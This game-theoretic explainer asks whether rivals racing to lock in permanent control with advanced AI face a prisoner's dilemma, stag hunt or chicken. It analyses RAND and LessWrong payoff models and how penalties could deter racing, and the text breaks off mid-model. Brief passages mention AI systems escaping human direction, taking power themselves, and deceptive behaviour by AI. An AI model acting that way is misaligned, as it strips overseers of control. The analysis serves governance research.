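# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes rivals who could lock in permanent control with advanced AI

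## Lock-in, its possible authors, and the games used to describe them

Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, so entrenched that nobody can undo it for a very long time. In AI-enabled lock-in, a government, company or faction uses AI systems to take control and keep it, even through a rebellion, foreign invasion or ruler's death that would once have ended it. More than one actor could attempt this, so writers on AI governance have described the rivals as players in a game, usually the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken. Each game implies a different way to keep the rivals from racing one another to permanent control.

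The word "cannot" in the plain definition leaves unclear who is unable to make the change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, avoid this problem by defining lock-in through uncertainty. A feature of the world is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, on which key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". That definition has the same problem as the plain one, because a ruler with a loyal army of machines could change his regime tomorrow, but he never will, and his subjects can't. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) treats such rulers as central cases, which is a good reason to prefer the definition by uncertainty. Riedel had earlier used a narrower definition,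 recorded in *What is lock-in?*, which requires a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. That seems too narrow, because several powers, each secure behind defences that no attacker could breach, might also freeze the division of the world between them. On any of these definitions, though, the loser of a contest for lock-in cannot try again.

### How AI could make control permanent

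*AGI and Lock-in* assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It then examines which of the things that have brought down past regimes could still do so.

Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can launch a coup or stand aside while somebody else does. A regime that handed their work to aligned AI systems, meaning systems that reliably pursue what the regime wants, would no longer run this risk. It would still need surveillance to guard against a popular uprising. Finnveden and colleagues think that even one AI watcher for every citizen would take up a small part of what an economy full of AI workers could produce. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips rented for about ten dollars an hour, and they judge the chips' combined computing speed to be probably similar to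 or greater than that of a human brain.

Successors have also tended to abandon a ruler's goals or drift away from them. How much this matters is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, whereas an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. But AI would do more than lengthen a reign. Software can store a detailed record of a goal, with error correction to prevent decay and copies in many places to guard against destruction. In hard cases, the regime could consult a fresh copy of the original system, which would not have drifted. Forethought compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

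Other states could also lock in control. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because Germany lost a war, so a permanent regime needs a military and economic lead that nobody can close. Forethought expects AI-driven growth to be steep enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one quite soon. The research institute RAND uses "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Whoever held such a lead could stop everyone else from building weapons of mass destruction or becoming a power of similar strength.

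These are claims about feasibility, and Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely anyone is to try. They are confident that a goal could be stored and a dominant position defended, but less certain that people could get AI systems to adopt the intended goal and keep it as the systems learn about a changing world. But if AI systems keep growing more capable and nobody solves the alignment problem, Finnveden and colleagues think the more likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI.

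A would-be ruler also doesn't need all the means of permanent control at the start. Forethought describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for ten years uses that time to make itself secure for twenty, then uses those twenty to prepare for the next forty. Rivals therefore have to fear the first secure decade, which might come well before anyone can build a regime that lasts forever.

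### Who might attempt it, and why

*Here Are The Pathways*, a survey of routes to lock-in on the forum LessWrong, includes plotters who use AI to seize a state, a state that emerges dominant from a conflict between great powers, and AI companies that accumulate economic and political power. It also includes AI systems that take power for themselves. These are better treated as a risk to every rival than as another rival, because loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, would be as much a disaster for the winner of a race as for the loser. The survey also covers slower routes, such as a gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more of society's work. That could happen without anyone intending it, and a game between two rivals does little to explain it.

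Ambition is one reason to want permanent control, and history has many examples of it. Forethought adds a reason that could move decent people. Holding power helps a group protect whatever it values, and declining to lock in its values may even look "morally reckless" if that leaves society open to a later fascist takeover. A committed fascist can reason the same way about liberal democracy. The wish to rule and the wish not to be ruled by the other side can differ in strength, so a government with no wish to rule the world might still race because it dreads its rival's victory.

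Yet each of these actors may prefer a future in which nobody gains lasting control. The games are meant to describe this situation, where several actors could attempt a lock-in and each has to choose without being sure what the others will do.

### Two players, two moves, four outcomes

In the simplest model, two players, A and B, each choose between racing and restraint. Racing means pushing as fast as possible for AI that could give lasting control over the rival. Restraint means slowing down, pausing or sharing power so that no one gains such control. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the outcome depends on both choices.

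| | B shows restraint | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A shows restraint** | An open future with power shared (R for both) | B's lock-in (S for A, T for B) |
| **A races** | A's lock-in (T for A, S for B) | A contest that may end in war or loss of control (P for both) |

The letters are the traditional abbreviations for payoffs, which measure how much a player likes an outcome. R (reward) is what each player gets if both show restraint, T (temptation) is what a player gets if it alone races, S (sucker) is what it gets if it alone shows restraint, and P (punishment) is what each gets if both race. For most purposes only the ranking matters, so a payoff of 4 is better than a payoff of 2 but not necessarily twice as good. Payoffs can also reflect unselfish aims, such as those of a democracy that races purely to save the world from a dictator.

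A race that both sides run could end with A in charge, with B in charge, in a war, or with neither side in control of its own machines. A player's P is roughly an average of the payoffs from these outcomes, weighted by how probable the player thinks each one is. S is simpler because the rival just wins. Sensible people can therefore disagree about whether P is better or worse than S. The ranking matters because P is worse than S in chicken but better than S in the prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt.

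In game theory, a dominant move is one that is better for a player whatever the rival does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves from which neither player gains by changing its own move alone. One would expect rational players to settle on an equilibrium, though they may not like the outcome.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked on puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which pursued game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of Stanford psychologists. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison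 but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

Silence is the cooperative move, and the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. If the partner stays silent, confessing brings freedom instead of a token sentence. If the partner confesses, confessing still brings a shorter term than silence would. Confession is therefore dominant, so both prisoners confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Flood and Dresher seem to have valued the puzzle as a counterexample to the view that a game's equilibria are its natural "solutions".

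In a prisoner's dilemma over lock-in, racing wins permanent control if the rival holds back, and at least prevents subjection if the rival races. Both sides therefore race, although both would have preferred to hold back and keep the future open.

### The stag hunt

The story behind the stag hunt comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives typical payoffs: 4 each for the stag, 3 for a hare whatever the other hunter does, and 0 for anyone who hunts the stag alone.

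The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that R is above T, so a hunter who is sure of his partner has no reason to desert him. But P is still above S, so a hunter who expects his partner to desert does better by deserting too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first. It is also called the assurance game or the trust dilemma. Two rivals would be in a stag hunt if neither wanted permanent control for itself, or if each thought its own victory so likely to end in losing control of the AI that it preferred an open future. They might still race, because neither could be confident that the other had the same preference.

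### Chicken

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Swerving corresponds to restraint. The payoffs rank T above R above S above P, and *A game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* sets them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each driver does better to drive on if the other will swerve, and to swerve if the other will drive on, so neither move is dominant. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, and in each of them one player wins and the other gives way.

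If rivals in AI are playing chicken, each would rather live under the other's lock-in than race to the end, because a contest would be ruinous, through war or loss of control. Nor can a player escape the game by declining to play. Refusing the dare is in principle the same as accepting it and swerving, so a government that stays out of a race while its rival runs has, for practical purposes, yielded.

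Two other games, harmony and deadlock, present no cooperation problem. In harmony, restraint is the better choice for each player whatever the other does. In deadlock, racing is the better choice whatever the other does, and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

### Two questions that sort the games

Set side by side, the three games differ less than their stories do. The stag hunt can be had from the prisoner's dilemma by swapping R and T, and chicken by swapping P and S. There is a reason for this. Suppose that each player prefers the rival to show restraint, whatever it does itself, and that mutual restraint beats mutual racing. Suppose also that to be the lone racer is better than to be the only one holding back. These are the conditions that *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lays down for what it calls generalized social dilemmas, and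 they seem reasonable for lock-in. They put T and R in the top two places and P and S in the bottom two, which leaves just two comparisons open, and each is the answer to a question one could put to a player:

- Would you race if you were sure the rival would not? The gain from doing so, T minus R, is the player's temptation.
- Would you race if you were sure the rival would? That gain, P minus S, is the player's fear.

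Much of the literature calls temptation "greed". "Greed" and "fear" refer only to payoffs, as *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes explicit, so a government can have a large fear in this sense even if its ministers are not afraid. Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, divide each payoff difference by the gap between the best and worst payoffs, which puts both on a scale from −1 to +1. They then sort games by the two signs, which gives four combinations.

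| Race if the rival shows restraint? (temptation) | Race if the rival races? (fear) | Game | Ranking | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Enforcement: detect and punish racing until it no longer pays |
| No | Yes | Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Assurance: give each side good reason to believe the other is showing restraint |
| Yes | No | Chicken | T > R > S > P | Commitment: visibly give up the freedom to choose later, so that the rival must adjust |
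| No | No | Harmony | R > T > S > P | None needed |

Deadlock is missing from the table because it gives the same two answers as the prisoner's dilemma. The two games differ in the sign of R minus P, which *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* calls the value of exchange. It is positive in the prisoner's dilemma and negative in deadlock. The sign is worth checking before anyone proposes a treaty, because two rivals who both believe they would win a race may prefer racing to mutual restraint.

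The signs of the differences between payoffs determine which game the rivals are playing, but the sizes of those differences matter too. A rival who expects to gain little from defecting will be easier to deter than one who expects to gain permanent control, although both may rank the outcomes in the same order.

The table also assumes that the rivals have the same preferences, and they may not. If A has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma and B those of the stag hunt, B would hold back if A did. But racing is better for A whatever B does, so if B knows A's preferences and takes A to be rational, B will expect A to race and will race too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. As in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, both race, though both would have preferred mutual restraint. One tempted rival is enough to produce this outcome, so the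 two questions have to be asked about each side separately.

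## What turns the same rivalry into one game or another

A rival's temptation and fear depend on how much better winning is than losing, how much caution slows a country down and how dangerous a race would be. People disagree about all three, and a small model can show which disagreements affect what game the rivals are playing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model built for RAND that needs only four numbers.

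### The RAND model

Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a "baseline" and an "accelerated" way of developing AGI. An accelerating country gains speed by taking resources away from reducing risk. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other adopts it later and receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the dangers of misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

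One more quantity makes the result easy to see: g = (0.5 − x)(A − B). A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first is worth A − B more than being second. So g is the value of the head start that accelerating buys. The four payoffs are then:

- R = 0.5A + 0.5B
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c, which equals R + g − c
- P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c, which equals R − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c, which equals R − g − c

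Temptation, T minus R, equals g − c. Fear, P minus S, equals g, which is always positive. If g is greater than c, each country has both temptation and fear, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, each has only fear, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Deadlock can't occur, because mutual restraint beats mutual racing by c.

The cost c affects temptation but not fear. Once one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the other does, so c doesn't affect the other's decision. A country that expects its rival to race will therefore race too, even if it thinks the danger is enormous.

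Chicken can't arise in the model for the same reason. A driver in chicken swerves because it is much worse for both cars to stay on course than for one to do so. In the model, the first racer already creates all the danger, so the second would remove none of it by giving way. Chicken requires temptation without fear, but temptation is always smaller than fear by c.

Abraham and colleagues list conditions for chicken in an appendix and call them unrealistic. The cautious country would have to be the likelier winner (x above one half), and either B would have to exceed A or the cost would have to be negative. Having B above A doesn't work, because both factors in g would then be negative, which makes g positive and brings back the fear. With their payoffs, chicken requires c < g < 0, so the cost would have to be negative, meaning that acceleration would benefit the world.

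Abraham and colleagues deliberately keep their model simple. They treat the two countries as identical, although the country that is ahead may face different incentives from the one behind. They also study repeated rounds, in which the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation.

### When a second racer adds risk

Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation their model's assumption that one accelerating country creates as much risk of catastrophe as two. They write that the game would change if two created more risk, but they don't work out how. The algebra below extends their model and is not taken from their paper.

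Let the shared cost be c1 if one country races and c2 if both do. T and S now contain c1, because in both cases there is one racer, while P contains c2:

- Temptation = g − c1
- Fear = g − (c2 − c1)

Each country compares the value of its head start, g, with the risk that its own racing would add. That added risk is c1 if its rival is cautious and c2 − c1 if its rival is racing. Chicken arises when g is above c1 and below c2 − c1, which is possible only if the second racer adds more risk than the first.

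Suppose A is 120, B is 20 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of getting 120 and a 30 percent chance of getting 20, which averages 90 before costs. Its cautious rival averages 50. Mutual restraint gives each country 70, so g is 20. Only the costs vary between rows of the table.

| c1 | c2 | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
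| 10 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 20 | −10 | 20 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 45 | 80 | 70 | 25 | 40 | 10 | −15 | Chicken |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 20 | −10 | −10 | Harmony |

In the chicken row, a country that races alone takes a fairly small risk and gains from it. But if its rival is already racing, it gets 25 by joining in and 40 by giving way. If both costs are higher, as in the last row, neither country wants to race.

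The danger of losing control of AI, taken alone, probably doesn't grow in this way. Suppose each racing country has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, independently of the other, and one escape is enough to ruin everybody. One racer then creates a 10 percent risk, and two create a 19 percent risk. The second racer adds slightly less risk than the first, so the game can't be chicken, however bad the ruin. It will be a prisoner's dilemma if ruin is a small loss compared with the prize, harmony if it is a large one, and a stag hunt in a narrow range in between.

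If only the winner's AI matters, a second racer adds even less risk. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while the loser's project does no harm. For two equally matched countries, at the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they consider, their formulas give a lone racer about an 82 percent chance of winning. One racer then brings a risk of about 12 percent, and two bring 15 percent. In a contest where the winner takes everything, the same formulas give a stag hunt if the catastrophe is between roughly 1.6 and 9 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Below that range the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it a harmony game.

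War is more likely to make the game chicken. If two countries are both close to a decisive advantage, each has a reason to strike before the other finishes, whereas a country that has given up the contest has less to fight for. Two racers may also cut more corners because each has a rival close behind. Either effect could make the second racer add more danger than the first. But a country that holds back from building AI might still bomb its rival's data centres, and in that case much of the risk of war belongs in c1. Whether the game is chicken therefore depends on what the side that holds back would do next.

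### What permanence does to the prize

In an ordinary technology race, the loser buys or copies the invention a few years later. RAND's model describes this case, since it makes B, the loser's payoff, positive. With lock-in, the loser can't recover, so B may be far below zero, and the winner's payoff, A, is larger because it lasts. Permanence therefore increases both A − B and g.

Suppose B in the example falls from 20 to −80 and nothing else changes. The gap between winning and losing doubles to 200, so g rises from 20 to 40, and R falls to 20. Temptation in the stag hunt row rises from −10 to 10, and fear in the chicken row rises from −15 to 5. All four rows are now prisoner's dilemmas, although no risk has changed. Both rivals now race, even in the stag hunt row, where they could have agreed to hold back if each trusted the other, and in the chicken row, where fear of a collision would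 have made one of them yield.

This dilemma may not ease with time. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares it with overfishing, where each fleet at first gains by taking too much. As the stock shrinks, so does the reward for cheating, and the fleets can punish one another season after season, so the problem comes to resemble a stag hunt. A lead in AI, by contrast, doesn't run out when its owner uses it and may well grow, and if the first rival to get there locks in control, the others have no later chance to punish it. The argument depends on what the rivals believe about the prize, since they would behave the same way if it were imaginary.

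But permanence can also increase the danger. People may find it as hard to regain control from an escaped AI system as from a victorious rival, so c should rise along with A − B. With B at −80, a cost above 40 would restore the stag hunt if it were the same whether one rival raced or both did. Permanence pushes towards the prisoner's dilemma only to the extent that the rivals expect the winner to keep control of its own AI systems.

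A smaller advantage from speed would also help. If careful development won almost as often as reckless development, with x at 0.45 instead of 0.3, the value of the head start would fall from 40 to 10, and a flat cost of 30 would give a stag hunt again. Abraham and colleagues note that this might happen if minor accidents provoked a public backlash that stalled the faster country. Safety methods that added little time would have the same effect.

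### Building a weapon and using it

So far the only choice considered has been whether to accelerate AGI development. But rivals make many choices, and each has its own payoffs.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with nuclear weapons, starting with the decision to build them. A country loses 1 by building, but if it gets the weapons first it can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder gains 1 and its victim loses 2, while two builders reach a standoff and lose 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each country does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither built.

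Once both countries have weapons that can survive an attack, the next decision is whether to use them. If both hold fire, neither loses anything. A country that attacks a peaceful rival suffers retaliation and ends up at −2. But if the rival is going to attack anyway, attacking too destroys some of its missiles and cuts the loss from 5 to 4. Each country wants to hold fire if the other will and attack if the other will, so the game is a stag hunt. If the weapons were perfectly secure, attacking would not reduce the loss, and the game would become harmony.

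The same countries with the same arsenals play two different games, and threatening to fire may create a third. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, classes brinkmanship as chicken, capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. So even if the nuclear arms race was a prisoner's dilemma, we can infer little from that about how a crisis between two nuclear powers would go. Anyone comparing AI with nuclear weapons has to state which nuclear decision they mean.

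### Does building AI resemble building a bomb or firing one?

The LessWrong essay is a reply to people who think rivals can't stop racing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that an arms control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be so easy and rewarding. Hunter Ash made a similar argument in a 2026 post by contrasting AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and leave it in a silo, but with AGI "making it and 'firing' it are the same action". Ash argued that a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent.

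The essay accepts that building AI resembles firing a weapon but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the race can be a stag hunt. The danger of losing control takes the place of retaliation because it threatens a country that moves first, even if its rival does nothing.

In the author's model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If neither builds, nothing happens and each gets 0. A side that wins and keeps control gets W, and the loser then gets −W. With probability p the winner loses control of its AI, and both sides suffer a disaster of size D. If both build, each is equally likely to win. The payoffs are:

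- R = 0
- T = (1 − p)W − pD
- P = −pD
- S = −(1 − p)W − pD

Fear is (1 − p)W, which is positive unless disaster is certain. Temptation equals T and disappears once p exceeds W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 50 percent, roughly Ash's figure. It falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the race is a stag hunt, and two sides that are sure of each other have no reason to break an agreement. The author concludes that a treaty would not strictly need enforcement and that the hard part would be verification and assurance.

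The title claims more than this. By the author's own formula, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever p is below the threshold, so the disagreement with Ash and Aschenbrenner is over two numbers, p and the ratio of D to W. For p, the author cites public estimates of 10 percent or more from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk. Those are estimates of catastrophe in general, whereas p is the chance that the winner of a race loses control, which could be higher or lower. Leaders also may not weigh victory and disaster as the author does. A commenter wrote that for an individual in power, superintelligence might make the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The author replied that governments are not yet taking this into account, though the heads of AI companies might be. For a leader who thought disaster only half as bad as victory was good, the threshold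 would be 67 percent.

The threshold doesn't change if defeat is worse or one side is likelier to win. But when p is low, a side may prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause if defeat is less bad than victory is good, or if one side is the favourite, which makes the game deadlock. Another assumption is that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's AI can cause disaster. As in RAND's model, a second racer then adds no risk, which rules out chicken.

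Grace (2026) also supports the essay's conclusion, arguing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the situation is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

### What the rivals are supposed to refrain from

In RAND's model, a worse outcome for the loser can tempt a country to race against a cautious rival, because the temptation depends on A − B, which grows as B falls. This can't happen in the LessWrong model, where the temptation depends on W, p and D and not on the loser's payoff.

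This is because restraint means different things in the two models. In RAND's model, cautious countries keep developing AGI, but more carefully, and one of them is certain to get it first. Each has a 50% chance of losing even if both are cautious, so a country that dreads defeat has a reason to cheat. In the LessWrong model, cautious countries stop developing AGI, and if both stop, neither loses. A country that dreads its rival's rule but doesn't want to rule would then be content not to resume.

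If rivals agree only to build the same technology more carefully, and the winner can still take permanent control, the prize and much of the temptation remain. A pause, or an agreement to share power no matter who gets there first, removes the threat that makes a defensive government race. A government that wants to rule may still be tempted, because permanence raises W.

### Deploying, sabotaging, and one round at a time

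The decision can also come late, when systems are nearly ready. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines whether to deploy AGI in a race already under way, and finds that the size of the possible disaster makes no difference. Suppose a country loses 10 by deploying, the system works safely half the time, and whoever goes first gets the whole prize. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than 20, whether each country would lose 100 or 1,000 in a disaster, because a country that waits suffers as much from its rival's failure as from its own. But deployment is worth it on average only if the prize exceeds 120 when the disaster loss is 100, or 1,020 when it is 1,000. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect to lose by it. The region widens as the possible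 disaster gets worse.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't launch a first strike survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to strike. A country that doesn't deploy AGI gets no such safety if, as Tan assumes, its rival deploys instead.

This is the same cancellation that removed c from fear in RAND's model. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas the countries in RAND's model choose before a race has begun, when each might still find the other cautious. So the finding that danger can't deter anyone applies to countries that are sure their rival will go ahead. If the rival might wait, the severity of a disaster affects the decision again. The cancellation also requires both countries' systems to be equally dangerous. A country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and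 that reason gets stronger as the potential disaster gets worse.

Breaking a race into rounds can also change the game. In the experimental game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs for one round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. P is greater than R, so each round is a deadlock. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the race. Two players who are always safe get 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe get 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the total risk passes about 13 percent. A manager who decides one quarter at a time might see no reason for an agreement that someone looking at the whole race would want.

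Rivals can also sabotage each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. An agreement that limited only the speed of development would not resolve this dilemma, because both countries could keep to the limit and still have an incentive to attack each other's laboratories.

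## The prisoner's dilemma and enforcement

The case for treating a contest over lock-in as a prisoner's dilemma has four premises: the winner's control lasts, the loser cannot recover, racing raises the chance of winning, and the danger that racing adds is smaller than the prize. In RAND's one-shot model, the first three increase g, the value of the head start, and the fourth keeps c, the shared danger, below g. If all four are true, racing is the dominant strategy, and an agreement to hold back will fail unless somebody can punish whoever breaks it.

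### The premises and their weak points

Aschenbrenner makes the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He too expects robotic soldiers and police to make a dictator's rule permanent, which requires the robots to obey. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checks the 2024 forecasts against later events and thinks that research on deceptive behaviour by AI systems weakens Aschenbrenner's optimism about safety. Aschenbrenner also warns that China could steal the weights of an American system (the numbers that make up a trained model) and use the copy to overtake the United States. If a laggard can steal from a leader, it may be able to steal from a winner too. Control would then last only if the winner had much better security than he thought American laboratories had.

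Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to argue that the loser could not recover. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even a lead of months might be enough. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but he argues that better sensors would find a nuclear-armed rival's submarines, tiny drones would disable its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that it would take two to five years to get from a sufficient AI lead to a breakout. A defender could use those years to build decoys, enlarge its arsenal, keep its forces on higher alert or find allies, although an attacker with better AI would adapt faster. The loser of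 the race might therefore still be able to hurt the winner for some years.

Speed matters in Aschenbrenner's account because a less cautious China could get through the last stage of development faster than the United States. But Abraham and colleagues list a possible second-mover advantage among their model's limitations, since a lagging developer may benefit from the leader's work. Easy copying would narrow the gap between winning and losing, and so reduce g. Theft would also make speed less useful, because a country that accelerates without securing its laboratories also speeds up whoever is stealing from them. Aschenbrenner himself wants the United States to build a lead of perhaps two years, so that it can use six months of it for safety when it needs to, rather than go as fast as possible at every stage. Only one side can have such a lead, and the other would have little reason to slow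 down.

Aschenbrenner expects "extreme safety risks" and argues that a close race would make them worse, so a comfortable American lead is the safest outcome available. On this argument, the danger is a reason to move faster. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and calculates it as the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of deploying safely. Suppose deployment costs a country 10, a disaster would cost it 100, and it believes its own system has a 60 percent chance of working safely, against 50 percent for its rival's. Stopping the rival from deploying first is then worth 10 to it, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so it would rather go first than second for any prize, however small. Both governments can believe that their own system is safer, but at most one of them can be right.

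The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if g is larger than c, and Aschenbrenner estimates neither. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because of the incentive to break out of it and "the fear that others will act on this incentive". Fear of the other side racing would, on its own, make the game a stag hunt. Unless each side would also want to race against a rival it knew to be holding back, his argument doesn't show that penalties are necessary.

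Some critics of arms control for AI make that claim about China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing favours such agreements because it intends to cheat. American courts would make American firms comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. The institute compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. If that is right, both countries will race, even if the United States has no wish to win. But German rearmament didn't threaten to turn the army against Berlin, whereas a Chinese leadership might fear losing control of its own superintelligence. Versailles also failed more because violations went unpunished than because they went undetected. In 1935 Hitler publicly announced conscription, in breach of the treaty, and no power made him reverse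 it.

American policy has not matched the premises very well either. Dubach notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Washington has licensed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. A government convinced that a few months' lead would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the chips. Officials may not believe the argument, or they may believe it but give way to commercial pressure.

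### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that a player that races is detected with probability d and, if detected, receives a penalty f. The expected penalty, d × f, reduces T and P, the two payoffs from racing, and leaves R and S unchanged. Temptation and fear therefore both fall by d × f. If d × f is greater than the original temptation, a player that expects its rival to show restraint will do the same. If it is also greater than the original fear, restraint is the dominant strategy.

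In the running example, temptation is 10 and fear is 20. With certain detection, the penalties work as follows.

| Penalty | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 | 65 | 70 | 45 | 40 | −5 | 5 | Stag hunt |
| 25 | 55 | 70 | 35 | 40 | −15 | −5 | Harmony |

With a penalty of 15, restraint is possible but not safe, because a country that expects its rival to race would still race and accept the penalty. A government that can impose only modest penalties will therefore also need assurance that its rival won't race. With a penalty of 25, neither country needs to trust the other.

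Weak detection quickly raises the penalty needed. If inspectors catch half of all racers, the penalty must be above 20 to remove temptation and above 40 to remove fear. If they catch one in ten, the thresholds rise to 100 and 200, respectively, while being first is worth only 120 in this example. Permanence also raises the penalty needed. When the loser's payoff falls from 20 to −80, temptation rises to 30 and fear to 40, so the penalty of 25 that had produced harmony leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

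The penalty also has to fall on both sides. Suppose American law imposes a penalty of 25 on the United States for racing, and China faces no penalty. The United States then holds back whatever China does, China races, and the payoffs are 40 for the United States and 80 for China. This is the outcome the National Institute for Public Policy fears. Domestic politics could produce it without a treaty. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and explains why a slowdown by one country alone would not work.

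If the punisher acts only against a lone racer, T falls but P stays at 60. Fear is still 20, so the result is a stag hunt however heavy the penalty. This limits a rival's power to punish, since it has no further penalty to impose once it is racing too.

A punisher must also act before the racer's control is secure. A lone racer in the example has a 70 percent chance of winning. If it can't be punished after winning, even perfect inspection allows a penalty only in the 30 percent of cases where it loses. The penalty then has to exceed 33, rather than 10, to remove the incentive to race. It would also fall on a country that had just lost the contest and might have little left to take. So others have to detect racing early, while the racer still depends on things they can withhold.

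### Repeated play and the threat of retaliation

The usual way to get cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is to repeat the game. A player that cheats in one round can expect punishment in the next, and if it cares enough about the future, the punishment outweighs the gain. This doesn't work if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, because no punishment can follow. Since both will cheat then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

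Restraint can survive when the number of rounds is unknown. Nobody knows when a contest for lock-in will end, but once one side wins, the loser has no further round in which to retaliate. Abraham and colleagues include both features in the repeated version of their model. In each round, each country chooses baseline or accelerated development. With probability p, AGI does not arrive, each country collects a return on its incremental progress, and play continues. With probability 1 − p, AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and play stops. The interim return is C each if both choose baseline development, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

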